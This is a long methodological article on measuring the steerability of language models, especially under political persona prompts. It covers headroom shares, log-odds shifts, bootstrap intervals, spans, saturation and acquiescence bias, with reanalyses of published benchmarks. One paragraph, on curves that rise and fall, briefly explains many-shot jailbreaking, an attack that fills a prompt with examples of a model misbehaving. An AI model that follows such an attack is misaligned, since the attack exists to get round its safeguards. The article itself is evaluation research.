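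However, normalized change can make an ineffective prompt look effective. Suppose the baseline is 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, and random error alone puts the steered score at 0.99 half the time and at 0.97 the other half. The headroom shares are +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel out. The normalized changes are 0.01/0.02 = +0.5 and −0.01/0.98 ≈ −0.01, which average about +0.25. According to PhysPort, Marx and Cummings consider the greater weight on gains an advantage of averaging individual changes. But it is a serious drawback for an auditor who wants to know whether a prompt has any effect.

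Both measures also hide answers that switch in opposite directions. *Losing it* (Miller, Lasry and colleagues, 2010) examined five years of data from Harvard and found that some correct answers became wrong after instruction, more often among students with low initial scores. Suppose a model gives 40 conservative answers out of 50 at baseline, and a conservative prompt switches six of the other ten to the conservative side but four of the 40 away from it. The net gain is two answers and the headroom share is 0.2. It would be more informative to report that the prompt switched 60 percent of the available answers to the conservative side and 10 percent of the baseline conservative answers away from it.

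### Recalculating the politics results

In the benchmark of Miehling and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had far more room to move down than up on politics. A single principle in the prompt gave it average range-scaled indices of 0.50 in the negative direction and 0.17 in the positive. Because the room was unequal, this roughly threefold difference doesn't by itself show that the model is easier to steer downward.

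Two of the benchmark's 32 dimensions have political names, "politically-liberal" and "politically-conservative". If the politics group consists of these two, the average ceilings are 0.21 upward and 0.79 downward. Dividing the indices by these ceilings gives headroom shares of 0.82 and 0.63, so upward steering moved the model's scores through more of the available room. (With poles at exactly 0 and 1, the shares are 0.80 and 0.64.) The next table repeats the calculation for three other models. Miehling and colleagues do not report these shares, which are calculated here from their published averages and depend on the assumption about which dimensions form the politics group.

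| Model | Index up | Index down | Share up | Share down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Granite-7b-lab | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Granite-13b-chat-v2 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

All four models moved further downward than upward by the range-scaled index. By the headroom share, two moved further upward and the other two moved about equally in both directions. The comparison for those two is approximate because the published indices have only two decimal places.

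The upward figure combines prompts for liberalism with prompts for conservatism, and the downward figure combines prompts against each, so neither measures movement to the left or to the right. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, had no room to rise on the liberal dimension, so its whole upward shift must have come from prompts for conservatism. An auditor who wants to know whether a model moves more easily to the left or to the right should therefore calculate a share for each dimension and direction before averaging.

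### Instability near the pole

Suppose a model's baseline is 0.98, its steered score is 0.99 and the pole is 1. The headroom share is then 0.5, but an error of 0.01 in the steered score would change the share to 0 or 1. An error in the baseline affects both the numerator and the denominator. A measured baseline of 0.97 gives a share of 0.67, and one of 0.99 gives 0.

If the errors in the two scores are independent and small compared with the headroom, the standard error of a share *h* is approximately

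√(σₛ² + (1 − *h*)²σ_b²) / (*P* − *b*)

where σₛ and σ_b are the standard errors of the steered and baseline means. Halving the headroom doubles the uncertainty.

Headroom is often small. In 48 of the 192 baselines that Miehling and colleagues published, the distance to the positive pole is less than 0.05, or about two and a half answers out of 50. Openness is typical, with a baseline above 0.9 in five of the six models.

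Physics education researchers disagree about how such ratios are distributed. Burkholder and colleagues argue that the normalized gains of classes approximately follow a Cauchy distribution, which has such heavy tails that it has no mean or standard deviation. Averages would then not converge as more classes are added. Coletta (2023), in *Evidence for a normal distribution of normalized gains*, argues in response that the gains are normally distributed. The worry is more pressing for steerability, because language models' baselines often come close to a pole, while class averages rarely come close to 100 percent.

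### Setting a minimum headroom

The easiest remedy is not to calculate the share when the headroom is too small. The formula for the standard error can help set the minimum. In the data of Bućan and colleagues, an average of ten runs had a standard error of about 1.5 points on a 100-point axis. With that much uncertainty, a model would need about 17 points of headroom for a share of 0.5 to have a standard error of at most 0.1.

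Excluding cases with too little room left on the scale removes some kinds of cases more than others. In the benchmark of Miehling and colleagues, requiring at least 0.1 of room would remove about a third of the cases for positive steering, mostly traits that developers train models to show, and none for negative steering.

Researchers can put these cases in their own category instead of dropping them. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) studied 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They steered the models by altering activations, not by prompting, and had a language model rate each trait from 0 to 100. They call a trait "natural" if its baseline is at least 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points. A trait with a baseline below 70 is "steerable" if steering adds at least 10 points, and "intractable" if steering adds little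 or the method fails. All nine traits related to completing tasks, such as resourcefulness and collaboration, were natural in both models. Steering raised them by an average of 3.8 points in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b.

These categories distinguish traits that had little room to rise from traits that didn't respond to steering, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are crude. A trait whose score rises from 88 to 97 has covered three quarters of the available room but still counts as natural, while one that rises from 75 to 90 fits none of the three definitions. They also found that steering produced the largest gains on traits the models don't normally show, such as hyperbole and sycophancy, which may be partly because those scores had more room to rise.

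### Averaging before dividing

When a study covers many dimensions, researchers can divide the average shift by the average headroom instead of averaging each dimension's ratio of shift to headroom. Hake (2006) illustrated the difference with a class of two students. One improved from 75 to 95 percent, a normalized gain of 0.8, and the other from 0 to 50 percent, a gain of 0.5. The two gains average 0.65. But the class gained 70 of the 125 points available, which gives 0.56, the figure Hake considered correct.

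Dividing the averages is the same as averaging the shares with each one weighted by its headroom. The share is least reliable when a dimension has almost no room, so such a dimension has almost no influence on the result. A dimension with no room at all can stay in the calculation, even though its own share is undefined. This method was necessary in the politics example because Llama-3-8B-Instruct had no upward headroom on the liberal dimension. Hake quotes a physics education study that used the method for similar reasons. The method kept students with perfect initial scores in the data and reduced the distortion from high scorers who did slightly worse the second time.

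The two methods can differ noticeably in real data. For a class of 105 students, Bao obtained 0.435 from the class averages and 0.364 from the average of individual gains. He attributes the gap to students with medium or high initial scores, many of whom made no progress or got worse. Reporting both figures in a steerability study would reveal any similar gap. Such a gap would suggest that prompts work less well on dimensions where the model starts close to the pole, although random error in the small headrooms could also cause it.

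### Bootstrap intervals

Two models can have the same headroom share with very different amounts of evidence behind it. Suppose each model answers 50 questions and no answer switches from positive to negative under the prompt. A model near the ceiling goes from 48 positive answers at baseline to 49 under the prompt, while a model near the middle of the scale goes from 24 to 37. The first model switched one of the two answers that weren't already positive, and the second switched 13 of 26, so both have a share of 0.5.

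A bootstrap redraws the 50 questions with repeats allowed, keeping each question's baseline and steered answers together. The interval covers the middle 95 percent of the recalculated shares. The bias that Hung found in bootstrap intervals for distances does not arise in the same way here, because the shift can be positive or negative and its errors can cancel.

For the near-ceiling model, about 13 percent of the draws contain neither of the two available questions, so the share is undefined. Another 23 percent contain only the question that switched, which gives a share of 1, and 23 percent contain only the one that did not, which gives 0. The 95 percent interval therefore runs from 0 to 1, so the data barely constrain the share. The interval for the mid-scale model runs from about 0.31 to 0.69. Both intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. A study with several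 wordings of the persona prompt should redraw the wordings as well.

### Shifts in log-odds

A shift in log-odds avoids dividing by the headroom. With *n* questions, *x* positive answers at baseline and *y* under the prompt, it is

log-odds shift = ln[(*y* + 0.5)/(*n* − *y* + 0.5)] − ln[(*x* + 0.5)/(*n* − *x* + 0.5)]

The added halves keep the result finite when a model gives the same answer to every question. The near-ceiling model's shift is ln(49.5/1.5) − ln(48.5/2.5), or 0.53. The mid-scale model's shift is ln(37.5/13.5) − ln(24.5/26.5), or 1.10, about twice as large.

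The standard error is roughly the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts in the formula. It is 1.05 for the near-ceiling model, which gives a 95 percent interval from −1.5 to 2.6, and 0.42 for the mid-scale model, which gives an interval from 0.3 to 1.9. These intervals treat the baseline and steered answers as independent, so they are probably too wide when the same questions are asked both times. The counts still give little information near a pole when the shift is measured in log-odds, and the wider interval reflects this. Answer probabilities, where available, give more information than these counts.

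In log-odds, the politics result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct reverses again. An average downward index of 0.50 means the liberal and conservative scores together fell by 0.98. The conservative score could fall by at most 0.574, so the liberal score must have fallen from 0.990 to 0.584 or lower, a change in log-odds of at least 4.3. In the upward direction, if prompts for liberalism had no effect, the conservative score rose from 0.584 to about 0.917, a change of 2.1. The 4.3 is uncertain because the baseline was at the highest value the method can produce, but even a true baseline of 0.97 would give 3.1. The model moved further down than up in points and, on at least one dimension, in log-odds, but it used a larger share of the available room when moving up.

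### Choosing the end point

The formula also needs a value for *P*. The usual choice is the end of the scale, which has the advantage of being the same for every model and independent of the results, though it depends on the instrument. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to express emotions such as anger and joy. Asked to choose its emotional state from a list, the model picked the intended one 100 percent of the time under every type of prompt in their main comparison. In open-ended tasks, where GPT-4o judged which emotion a text expressed, the success rate ranged from 74.6 percent for a simple instruction to 87.3 percent for a strongly worded prompt with examples. When a score has reached the end of its scale, using a harder task may therefore help more than changing the formula.

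A second option is to set *P* at the best score any prompt has reached, because the end of the scale may be unattainable. This should be the best score across all models. If each model had its own end point, a model that started at −4 and never got past −3 would get a share of 1 for reaching −3. But with a shared end point, old results change when someone writes a better prompt. If the best score so far is +6, a model that moves from −4 to +3 has a share of 7/10, or 0.70. If a new prompt reaches +9, that model's share falls to 7/13, or 0.54.

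Researchers must also decide which records count. Banayeeanzade and colleagues achieved the highest open-ended success rate in their main comparison, 92.4 percent, by altering the model's activations. The resulting text scored only 2.4 out of 5 for fluency, below the minimum of 4 they required for further analysis.

The third option for the end point is the average position of a real group. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) measures models against human-level alignment with particular communities and reports that some fall short by more than 15 percentage points. On a political axis, suppose surveyed conservatives average +3. A model that moves from −4 to +3 then has a share of 1, compared with 0.5 if the end point is +10. A model that overshoots to +9 has a share of 13/7, or 1.86. A share above 1 is a sign that the model may be caricaturing the group.

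Using a human group's average score as the end point can cause problems in the middle of the scale as well as at its ends. If surveyed socialists average −3 and the model's baseline is −4, the model is already to the left of the group it is meant to imitate. A socialist prompt that moves it to −8 gives a share of (−8 + 4)/(−3 + 4), or −4, although the model moved left as instructed. If the baseline were −3, the share would be undefined. The model's distances from the group before and after steering are easier to interpret than the share.

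## Measuring reach and response to stronger prompts

A displacement or a headroom share measures the effect of one persona prompt. It takes scores from at least two steered conditions to measure how far apart two opposite prompts push a model's scores, or to tell whether a more forceful version of the same prompt pushes them further.

### The span between opposite prompts

The span is the score under a prompt for one pole minus the score under a prompt for the other. It should be reported with its sign, because a model that does the opposite of both prompts could have a span of the same size as one that follows them. On the economic axis of Bianchi and colleagues, "yes" favours free markets and the span is the left-prompted score minus the right-prompted score, so a model that follows its prompts should have a negative span.

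The maximum span is the full length of the axis for every model, so a model that starts near one pole is not at a disadvantage. Using the span also avoids the difficulty of scoring a baseline that is mostly neutral answers or refusals.

The span between a model's scores under two opposing prompts doesn't show how far each prompt moved it from its baseline. Two models might both start at −4 on the economic axis. The first stays at −4 when prompted as a socialist and moves to +7 as a conservative, while the second moves to −8 and +3. Both have an 11-point span, but the first gives a socialist user only its default answers. An auditor who has the baseline can report movement in each direction separately, as 0 points left and 11 right for the first model, and 4 left and 7 right for the second.

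Real models can be more lopsided than that. Bernardelle and colleagues added the label "left-libertarian" or "right-authoritarian" to each of their 200,000 persona descriptions. They published the average shift each label produced from the baseline, which here is the answers under the same descriptions without a label. The span is the difference between the two shifts. The table shows it for the economic axis of the Political Compass, where positive shifts are to the right.

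| Model | Shift under the left label | Shift under the right label | Span (right minus left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | +0.68 | +1.42 | 0.74 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | +1.12 | +1.82 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.83 | +1.59 | −1.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.74 | +4.52 | 5.26 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.02 | +4.67 | 5.69 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.90 | +5.20 | 6.10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −1.77 | +5.55 | 7.32 |

Both labels moved Mistral and Zephyr to the right, the right-wing one slightly more, so their spans alone wrongly suggest a weak but correct response to both labels. Qwen2.5-7B ended up further right as a left-libertarian than as a right-authoritarian, which its negative span shows. The other four models moved in the direction of each label, but the right-wing label accounts for 76 to 86 percent of their spans. Part of that imbalance may be because most of them started left of centre and so had more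 room to move right.

### Curves of score against prompt strength

Miehling and colleagues plot their two indices, γ⁺ and γ⁻, against the number of principles in the prompt, *k*, and call the result a steerability curve. Adding principles generally moves a model further from its baseline. The curves of more advanced models tend to reach higher values and flatten sooner. Miehling and colleagues think these models probably infer the intended behavior from the first few principles, so later ones add no new information.

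A curve can also flatten because the score has reached the end of the scale. The paper's main illustration is the dimension "ends-justify-means", on which the six models have baselines between 0.299 and 0.527. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has the lowest, so its γ⁻ can't exceed 0.29 however many principles the prompt contains, while its γ⁺ could reach 0.71. If its negative curve levels off near 0.29, the model has switched every answer it could, but if the curve levels off at 0.15, adding principles has stopped moving the score about halfway to the limit. Drawing each limit on the plot as a horizontal line would let readers distinguish the two cases.

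A flat curve of yes-or-no answers can also hide changes in what a model writes. In Miehling and colleagues' free-text test about starting arguments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered yes whether it was given one, two or three disagreeable principles, so a yes-or-no score would be flat from the first principle on. But with one principle, the model wrote that it loved to get into debates, and with three, it wrote that it was all about winning.

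Some curves rise and then fall, with the most pronounced cases in Phi-3-medium. Miehling and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a defence against *many-shot jailbreaking* may explain some of them. In this attack, a user fills the prompt with many examples of a model misbehaving to get the model to continue the pattern. A long list of principles looks similar, so a model that resists such attacks might also resist the list.

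Small dips may be due to chance. For scores near the middle of the scale, the standard error is about 0.07 for a profile of 50 randomly drawn questions and about 0.03 for an average over five such profiles. Two neighbouring points on the curve could then differ by 0.09 without any real change. Researchers can reduce this noise by asking the same questions at every *k* and by adding principles to the same list instead of drawing a new list each time.

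Bianchi and colleagues found no such reversals. As they raised the number of example questions in the prompt from one to nine, the gap between left-prompted and right-prompted scores grew steadily under both of their scoring methods. This may be because each example covered a different topic, such as vaccine mandates or the death penalty, whereas the principles in the other benchmark all describe the same trait and soon repeat each other. Their list had only nine topics, so the gap might still level off with a longer list.

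### Saturation under extreme personas

*Saturation* is the point past which a stronger prompt moves a model no further from its baseline, or moves it less. Bućan and colleagues tested three persona intensities, which gives three points on a curve for each ideological direction. On the economic left, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-5 and Grok-4.3 moved less under the revolutionary leftist persona than under the intermediate one, measured in two dimensions on the economic and society axes. On the economic axis alone, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview also moved less, which makes five of the seven models.

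The two counts differ because a two-dimensional displacement can grow while one of its components shrinks. If the intermediate persona moves a model 40 points on the economic axis and 10 on the society axis, the displacement is 41.2. If the extreme persona moves it 37 and 20 points, the displacement rises to 42.1, even though the economic shift is smaller. The economic axis gives the more relevant count because these personas take positions only on economics.

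One explanation that Bućan and colleagues discuss is that developers may have trained the models to resist extreme positions. Neutral answers nearly vanished under the extreme persona, so any such resistance did not take that form. But a model could also resist by answering "agree" where it had answered "strongly agree" under the intermediate persona, and this would not change the neutral rate.

Alternatively, the prompts may have pushed the models past the range of views they learned in training. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) found that language models represent political ideology roughly as a direction in their activations, which researchers can strengthen or weaken. Bućan and colleagues reason that going beyond the learned range might weaken a prompt's effect or reverse it. A simpler version of this idea is diminishing returns, since most of the models already started on the left, but that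 would explain a flat curve better than a falling one.

The persona text or the questionnaire could produce the same pattern without any resistance in the model. A revolutionary who regards all wealth as theft might reject a proposition about regulating private companies because he wants to abolish them, while a moderate socialist would agree with it. If the questionnaire counts agreement as left-wing, the more radical persona gets the less left-wing score. The model has portrayed the revolutionary accurately, but the questionnaire's axis cannot represent his view.

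Chance is harder to rule out than the number of models suggests. If the other models vary between runs as much as DeepSeek did in the authoritarian condition, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 2 points, so a retreat of 3 or 4 points could be random. Bućan and colleagues treat their counts as descriptive because the results of formal tests depend on the unit of analysis. Repeated runs can be used to test whether these two texts produce different scores. Finding out whether the retreat would recur with other questions requires a test across propositions, which is harder to pass.

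The data don't distinguish between these explanations, because all of them predict a slightly lower economic score and the commercial services return only the answers. Each intensity also has only one text, so strength and wording change together. Several paraphrases at each intensity would show whether the wording is responsible, and a questionnaire with more radical propositions would show whether the axis is too short. Testing for trained resistance would require open-weight models from before and after safety training. Bućan and colleagues have published the raw answers, so researchers can already check which propositions produce the retreat. If it comes mainly from those about reform and regulation, the revolutionary's politics would explain it better than a general resistance to extremes.

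Stronger personas also made the models move more alike. For each model, Bućan and colleagues calculated how far the average answer to each of the 70 propositions had shifted from the baseline, then correlated these shifts between every pair of models. Across the three authoritarian personas, from weakest to strongest, the average rank correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.77 and then to 0.79. They note that this would be expected if the models had a limited trained range. The rise could also have less interesting causes. Small shifts contain relatively more random variation, which lowers the correlations at moderate intensity. At the highest intensity, if all the models give the same extreme answers, their shifts differ only as much as their baselines, which were already similar.

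### Slopes

A slope reduces a whole curve to one number. Researchers who steer a model through its activations can set the strength precisely, so they can fit a straight line to the average responses at several strengths. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* takes this measure from Daniel Tan and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024. If λᵢ are the strengths, *m*ᵢ the average responses, and λ̄ and *m̄* their means, then

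slope = Σ (λᵢ − λ̄)(*m*ᵢ − *m̄*) / Σ (λᵢ − λ̄)²

A high baseline raises every response by the same amount and leaves the slope unchanged. Across six models and 38 datasets, the slope had a correlation of 0.76 with a measure of how cleanly the activations for positive and negative answers separate, so it can be partly predicted.

A straight line fits a saturating curve poorly. The table shows three hypothetical models, each measured at prompt strengths 0, 1 and 2.

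| Model | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Saturating | 0 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Reversing | 0 | 40 | 30 | 15 |

All three have the same slope because, with three equally spaced strengths, the formula reduces to half the difference between the last response and the first, so the middle response has no effect. For the saturating model, the fitted line passes through 5, 20 and 35. The line is ten points too low at strength 1, and at strength 3 it predicts a response of 50, although the model's response levelled off at 30.

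The slope also depends on which strengths the researcher tests. If the saturating model stays at 30, adding a measurement at strength 3 lowers its slope from 15 to 9, and another at strength 4 lowers it to 6, even though the model is no less steerable. Two slopes are comparable only if they come from the same strengths. Even then, a model that responds fully to a weak prompt may get the same slope as one that needs a strong prompt.

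The intensity of a political persona also has no natural unit. Numbering the three levels of Bućan and colleagues 1, 2 and 3 would assume that the steps between them are equal. The slope of a line fitted to those levels would also not depend on the result for the intermediate persona, which moved five models further on the economic axis than the extreme one did. A study that needs a single number could give the largest shift and the strength at which it occurred. If it reports a slope, it should also give the share of variance that the line explains, which is 100 percent for the steady model, 75 percent for the saturating one and 52 percent for the reversing one.

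### Coverage of a two-axis plane

*Coverage* extends the span to two axes. It is the share of their plane that prompts can move a model across and, like the span, it doesn't use the baseline. Researchers have calculated it in two quite different ways.

The twelve main personas of Bućan and colleagues each take a position on only one axis. The resulting scores clustered in two regions, one left-wing and progressive, the other right-wing and traditional, with few in the left-traditional and right-progressive quadrants. No prompt had asked for those combinations, so Bućan and colleagues ran two pilot studies with compound personas that take a position on two axes at once. The first pilot combined economics with government (liberty to authority), and the second combined economics with society (progress to tradition). Each pilot had four personas, one for each corner of its plane, such as the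 "Faithful Distributist", who is left-wing on economics and traditional on social questions. All seven models answered the 70 propositions five times under each persona and five times without one, which gave 12,250 answers per pilot.

To calculate coverage, Bućan and colleagues join a model's four average positions into a quadrilateral and divide its area by the area of the plane. Coverage ranged from 12.8 to 38.7 percent in the first pilot and from 10.6 to 32.9 percent in the second. These percentages look small compared with the movement along each axis because area is the product of two lengths. A square that covers 38.7 percent of the plane has sides of 62 points out of 100, and one that covers 10.6 percent has sides of 33.

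The models came closer to some corners than to others. In the second pilot, all seven ended nearer on average to the left-progressive and right-traditional corners than to the other two, by 5.8 to 12.9 points. In the first, six of the seven ended nearer to the left-libertarian and right-authoritarian corners, by 2.7 to 11.4 points, and Grok showed almost no difference. Across both pilots, 13 of the 14 gaps are in the direction of these familiar combinations, and a one-sided signed-rank test on all 14 gives a p-value below 0.001. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the gaps are not independent. Each model contributes two, and both pilots use the same questionnaire and economic axis. The separate p-values are safer, at 0.016 for the first pilot and 0.008 for the second, which is the lowest possible with seven models.

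The models may be harder to steer toward unusual combinations of views, as Liu, Diab and Fried found for other traits. But the questionnaire could also be the cause, because some of its propositions count toward several axes at once. In a questionnaire with three equally weighted propositions, for example, one might measure only economics, another only society, and agreement with the third might count as both left-wing and progressive. To score as fully left-wing and fully traditionalist, a respondent would have to both agree and disagree with the third, so no set of answers reaches that corner of the plane. The closest possible position is 25 points short on each axis, and the reachable positions cover only 75 percent of the plane.

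Bućan and colleagues say that separating the two causes would require another questionnaire or new paraphrases. But their published weights can already be used to separate them partly, because the weights determine which positions any respondent could reach on the existing questionnaire. To remove the part of the effect that comes from the scoring rule, one could divide a model's coverage by the area of the reachable positions, and measure its distance from the reachable position nearest the corner instead of from the corner itself.

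Coverage from four prompts is a lower bound on what a model could reach, provided that prompts can place the model anywhere inside the quadrilateral. The model may also reach positions outside the quadrilateral's straight sides, and since each compound persona had only one wording, a better prompt might move a corner further out. The pilots did not test whether prompts can reach the whole interior. Milder personas would probably fill much of it, but a model that could reach only the four corners would get the same coverage as one that could reach every point between them.

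Bernardelle and colleagues count only positions that a model actually reached, so they need no such assumption. They divide the Political Compass into a grid and count the cells that contain the score of at least one of their 200,000 personas, used without political labels. By this count, every model above 70 billion parameters covered more of the compass than any smaller model. Coverage also rose with size within model families, from 13.95 to 36.70 percent for Qwen2.5 and from 35.11 to 49.06 percent for Llama-3.1. Every model covered more of the left-libertarian quadrant than of any other.

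A single persona out of 200,000 is enough to fill a cell, so coverage depends on rare cases. Llama-3.1-70B covers far more of the plane than Llama-3.1-8B, but its scores lie slightly closer to their centre on average (1.45 points compared with 1.52). The larger model gives most personas similar scores and a few personas very unusual ones. Average distance is more useful to an auditor who wants to know what typical users will see, and coverage is more useful to one who is worried about the most extreme persona.

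Coverage also depends on the number of personas. If one description in 100,000 would move a model into a certain cell, a set of 200,000 has an 86 percent chance of filling it, and a set of 20,000 has an 18 percent chance. Adding personas can only raise coverage, so the measured figure is also a lower bound. A coarser grid raises it too. The figures are not comparable with those of Bućan and colleagues, who used a different questionnaire and counted the whole interior of a quadrilateral.

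Random answers can also fill cells. With the variances implied by Debevc and colleagues' reconstruction of the scoring rule, a model that answered at random 200,000 times would reach roughly a third of a 1,000-cell grid, about as much as the best of the smaller models. The personas clearly had some systematic effect, since business-related descriptions moved scores to the right and history-related ones moved them to the left. Researchers could measure how much of the coverage comes from the personas by running the questionnaire equally often without any persona and counting the cells the model fills.

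## Checking that the persona caused the shift

A persona adds political views to a prompt, but it also makes the prompt longer, gives the model a character to play and sets a tone. Any of these could change the answers, and so could the wording of the questions. To attribute a shift to the persona's politics, researchers have to vary the politics while keeping everything else the same, or keep the politics the same while varying the other features.

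### A persona without politics

Bućan and colleagues tested whether a long persona would move a model even without ideological content. They wrote a neutral 228-word persona, "The Reflective Inquirer", to match the length of their most extreme political personas. It moved DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 by 3.94 points on the economic and society axes. The four extreme political personas moved the same model by an average of 37.78 points, almost ten times as far. The neutral persona's shift was not far above the noise floor of about 2.6 points, so it may have had hardly any effect.

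The reflective inquirer control rules out prompt length as the main cause of the shift, but it doesn't rule out tone. The extreme personas use absolute language, and the reflective inquirer presumably does not. Testing an equally fervent but unpolitical persona, such as a fanatical chess coach, would separate the effect of tone from that of political content.

The test also covered only DeepSeek, and other models might respond differently. Qwen3.6 Max Preview, for example, gives mostly neutral answers at baseline. If playing any character makes its answers less neutral, even an unpolitical persona could move its scores a long way.

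For the other six models, the best evidence comes from comparing opposite personas. Averaged over all seven models, the hardline authoritarian persona moved the government score 49.9 points toward authority, and the radical libertarian persona moved it 29.3 points toward liberty. The two texts share a template and are similar in length, but shared features can't push the score in opposite directions. A neutral control is still worth running to show how much of each shift would have happened under any persona.

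### Temperature

Bućan and colleagues also used only DeepSeek for their temperature check. The displacement was 41.2 points at a temperature of 0.1 and 45.8 at 0.7. All four axes moved in the same direction at both settings, so random sampling did not cause the shift.

The low-temperature figure comes from only two runs, so the 4.6-point difference could easily be due to chance. The check was also easy to pass because it used an extreme persona, and a moderate one would have left the model more undecided.

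### Reversed questions

In the main experiments of Bianchi and colleagues, "yes" always favoured economic or personal freedom. They then reversed every question, so that "yes" opposed it, and again put left-wing or right-wing example answers in the prompt. A model that has taken on the politics of the examples should now say "no" where it said "yes" before, and its political shift should stay the same. Gemma2:2b and the two GPT-5 models behaved this way. Most of the others shifted much more than before, but in the opposite direction to the one intended.

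A tendency to say "yes" can produce shifts in the wrong direction. A constant tendency mostly cancels out, because plasticity is the difference between two scores and the extra "yes" answers raise both. It doesn't cancel out if it depends on the prompt. For example, a model might say "yes" to 20 more questions out of 100 under a right-wing prompt than under a left-wing one, whatever the questions ask, without any change in its political views.

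| Economic questions | "Yes" under the left prompt | "Yes" under the right prompt | Apparent effect of the right prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("yes" favours free markets) | 50 | 70 | 20 points toward free markets |
| Reversed ("yes" opposes free markets) | 50 | 70 | 20 points away from free markets |

The model seems to obey its prompt on the original questions and defy it on the reversed ones. Only the average of the two results, zero, is correct. This is why a questionnaire needs equal numbers of items in each direction. If *O* is the increase in "yes" answers from the left prompt to the right prompt on the original questions, and *R* is the increase on the reversed ones, then

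shift in opinion = (*O* − *R*)/2

shift in the tendency to say "yes" = (*O* + *R*)/2

In the example, the formulas give 0 and 20. If the right prompt had also moved the model's real opinions 5 points toward free markets, *O* would be 25 and *R* would be 15. The formulas would then recover 5 and 20.

This simple account explains why the reversed questions shifted in the wrong direction, but not why they shifted more than the original ones. A likely reason is that the original questions left less room for movement. Suppose the model already says "yes" to 90 of the 100 original questions under the left prompt, but to only 50 of the reversed ones. Suppose also that the right prompt raises the odds of "yes" equally on both sets. If it takes the 50 to 70, it takes the 90 only to about 95. The shift is then small on the original questions (*O*), and large and in the wrong direction on the reversed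 ones (*R*). By the formula, this would mean that opinions moved against the prompt, although the prompt only made the model more likely to say "yes".

In that case, balanced items don't remove the error completely. The formula gives an opinion shift of about −7 points, although no opinion has changed. Researchers should therefore report the two halves of a balanced questionnaire separately. They could also compare the halves in log-odds, where the two increases in this example would be equal.

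### Do models tend to say "yes"?

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on questions about legal texts and concluded that in English they tend to say "no". He asked each question in several forms, including a neutral choice ("Valid" or "Void"), "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" The models answered "no" to the yes-or-no questions more often than they chose the second option in the neutral form. That comparison is misleading for the "disagree" question, because "no" there corresponds to the first option, "Valid".

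Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" questions directly avoids this problem. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of them, so its two percentages should average 50. The table gives these percentages for the 3,394 English questions, calculated from Braun's published counts.

| Model | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
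| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

By this test, four of the five models lean toward "yes", while GPT-4o barely leans either way. Llama-3.3-70B must have said "yes" to both versions of at least 30 percent of the questions. The questions are about the content of documents, with one wording per form, so the tendency may be weaker or stronger for political opinions. The models may also have overlooked the difference between "agree" and "disagree", which would have much the same effect on a questionnaire.

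### Leakage or answer habits?

Bianchi and colleagues suggest that data leakage may explain their result. The models may have been trained on similar questionnaires and learned how such tests work. Developers may also have trained the models not to depart from certain positions. The models would then hold back more when a question directly tests how liberal they are than when it tests the reverse.

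This could explain why the original questions produced smaller shifts, but not why the reversed questions produced shifts in the wrong direction. A model that holds back less should follow its prompt more closely. Leakage could produce shifts in the wrong direction if models responded to a reversed question as if it were a familiar one. But Bianchi and colleagues expanded their questionnaire from 20 questions to 200 partly to avoid familiar wording.

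The "yes" explanation has a weakness too. The example questions were a random mixture, so the left-wing and right-wing prompts both contained roughly equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. That removes the most obvious reason for a prompt to change how often a model answers "yes". Perhaps the smaller models, which ran in compressed versions, responded to the topic of a question and missed the words that reversed its meaning. Such a model would give the same answer to "stop subsidizing art" and "keep subsidizing art", so it would shift in the wrong direction on one of them.

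Nonpolitical questions would help test these explanations. Bianchi and colleagues already used some, such as whether people should take off their shoes when entering a home, to demonstrate the answer format. If left-wing and right-wing prompts changed the share of "yes" answers to a hundred such questions, leakage from political questionnaires could not explain the change.

### Results with balanced questions

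In their final experiment, Bianchi and colleagues alternated original and reversed questions, put nine examples in each prompt, and tested six models in six languages. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano moved on both axes in every language. Most of the other models moved little, and mainly on the personal axis.

In the earlier experiment with example answers, by contrast, most of the movement was on the economic axis. Some of that shift was therefore probably an artefact of asking every question in the same direction. The comparison is imperfect because most of the older, smaller models were not included in the final experiment, though GPT-4.1 was included in both.

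Llama-3.3-70B hardly moved in English. Bernardelle and colleagues had used political labels in persona descriptions and found a span of 6.1 points on the economic axis of the Political Compass for a model of the same name. The lack of movement may therefore reflect the example questions more than what the model can do.

Miehling and colleagues balanced positive and negative statements in their benchmark, partly to offset any preference for "yes", so a model that says "yes" to everything scores about 0.5. This keeps such a preference from making the baseline look one-sided, but it can create a false shift. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a baseline of 0.978 on agreeableness. If a prompt against agreeableness merely made it say "yes" to every statement, its score would fall to about 0.5, and the range-scaled index would be 0.49. Scoring the positive and negative statements separately would show that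 the model was accepting kind and hostile statements alike.

### Movement on other axes

A persona can also move scores on subjects it never mentions. In the first follow-up by Bućan and colleagues, the personas named only economic and government positions, but the society scores still spread over 31.7 to 62.1 points, compared with 50.3 to 83.2 on the economic axis.

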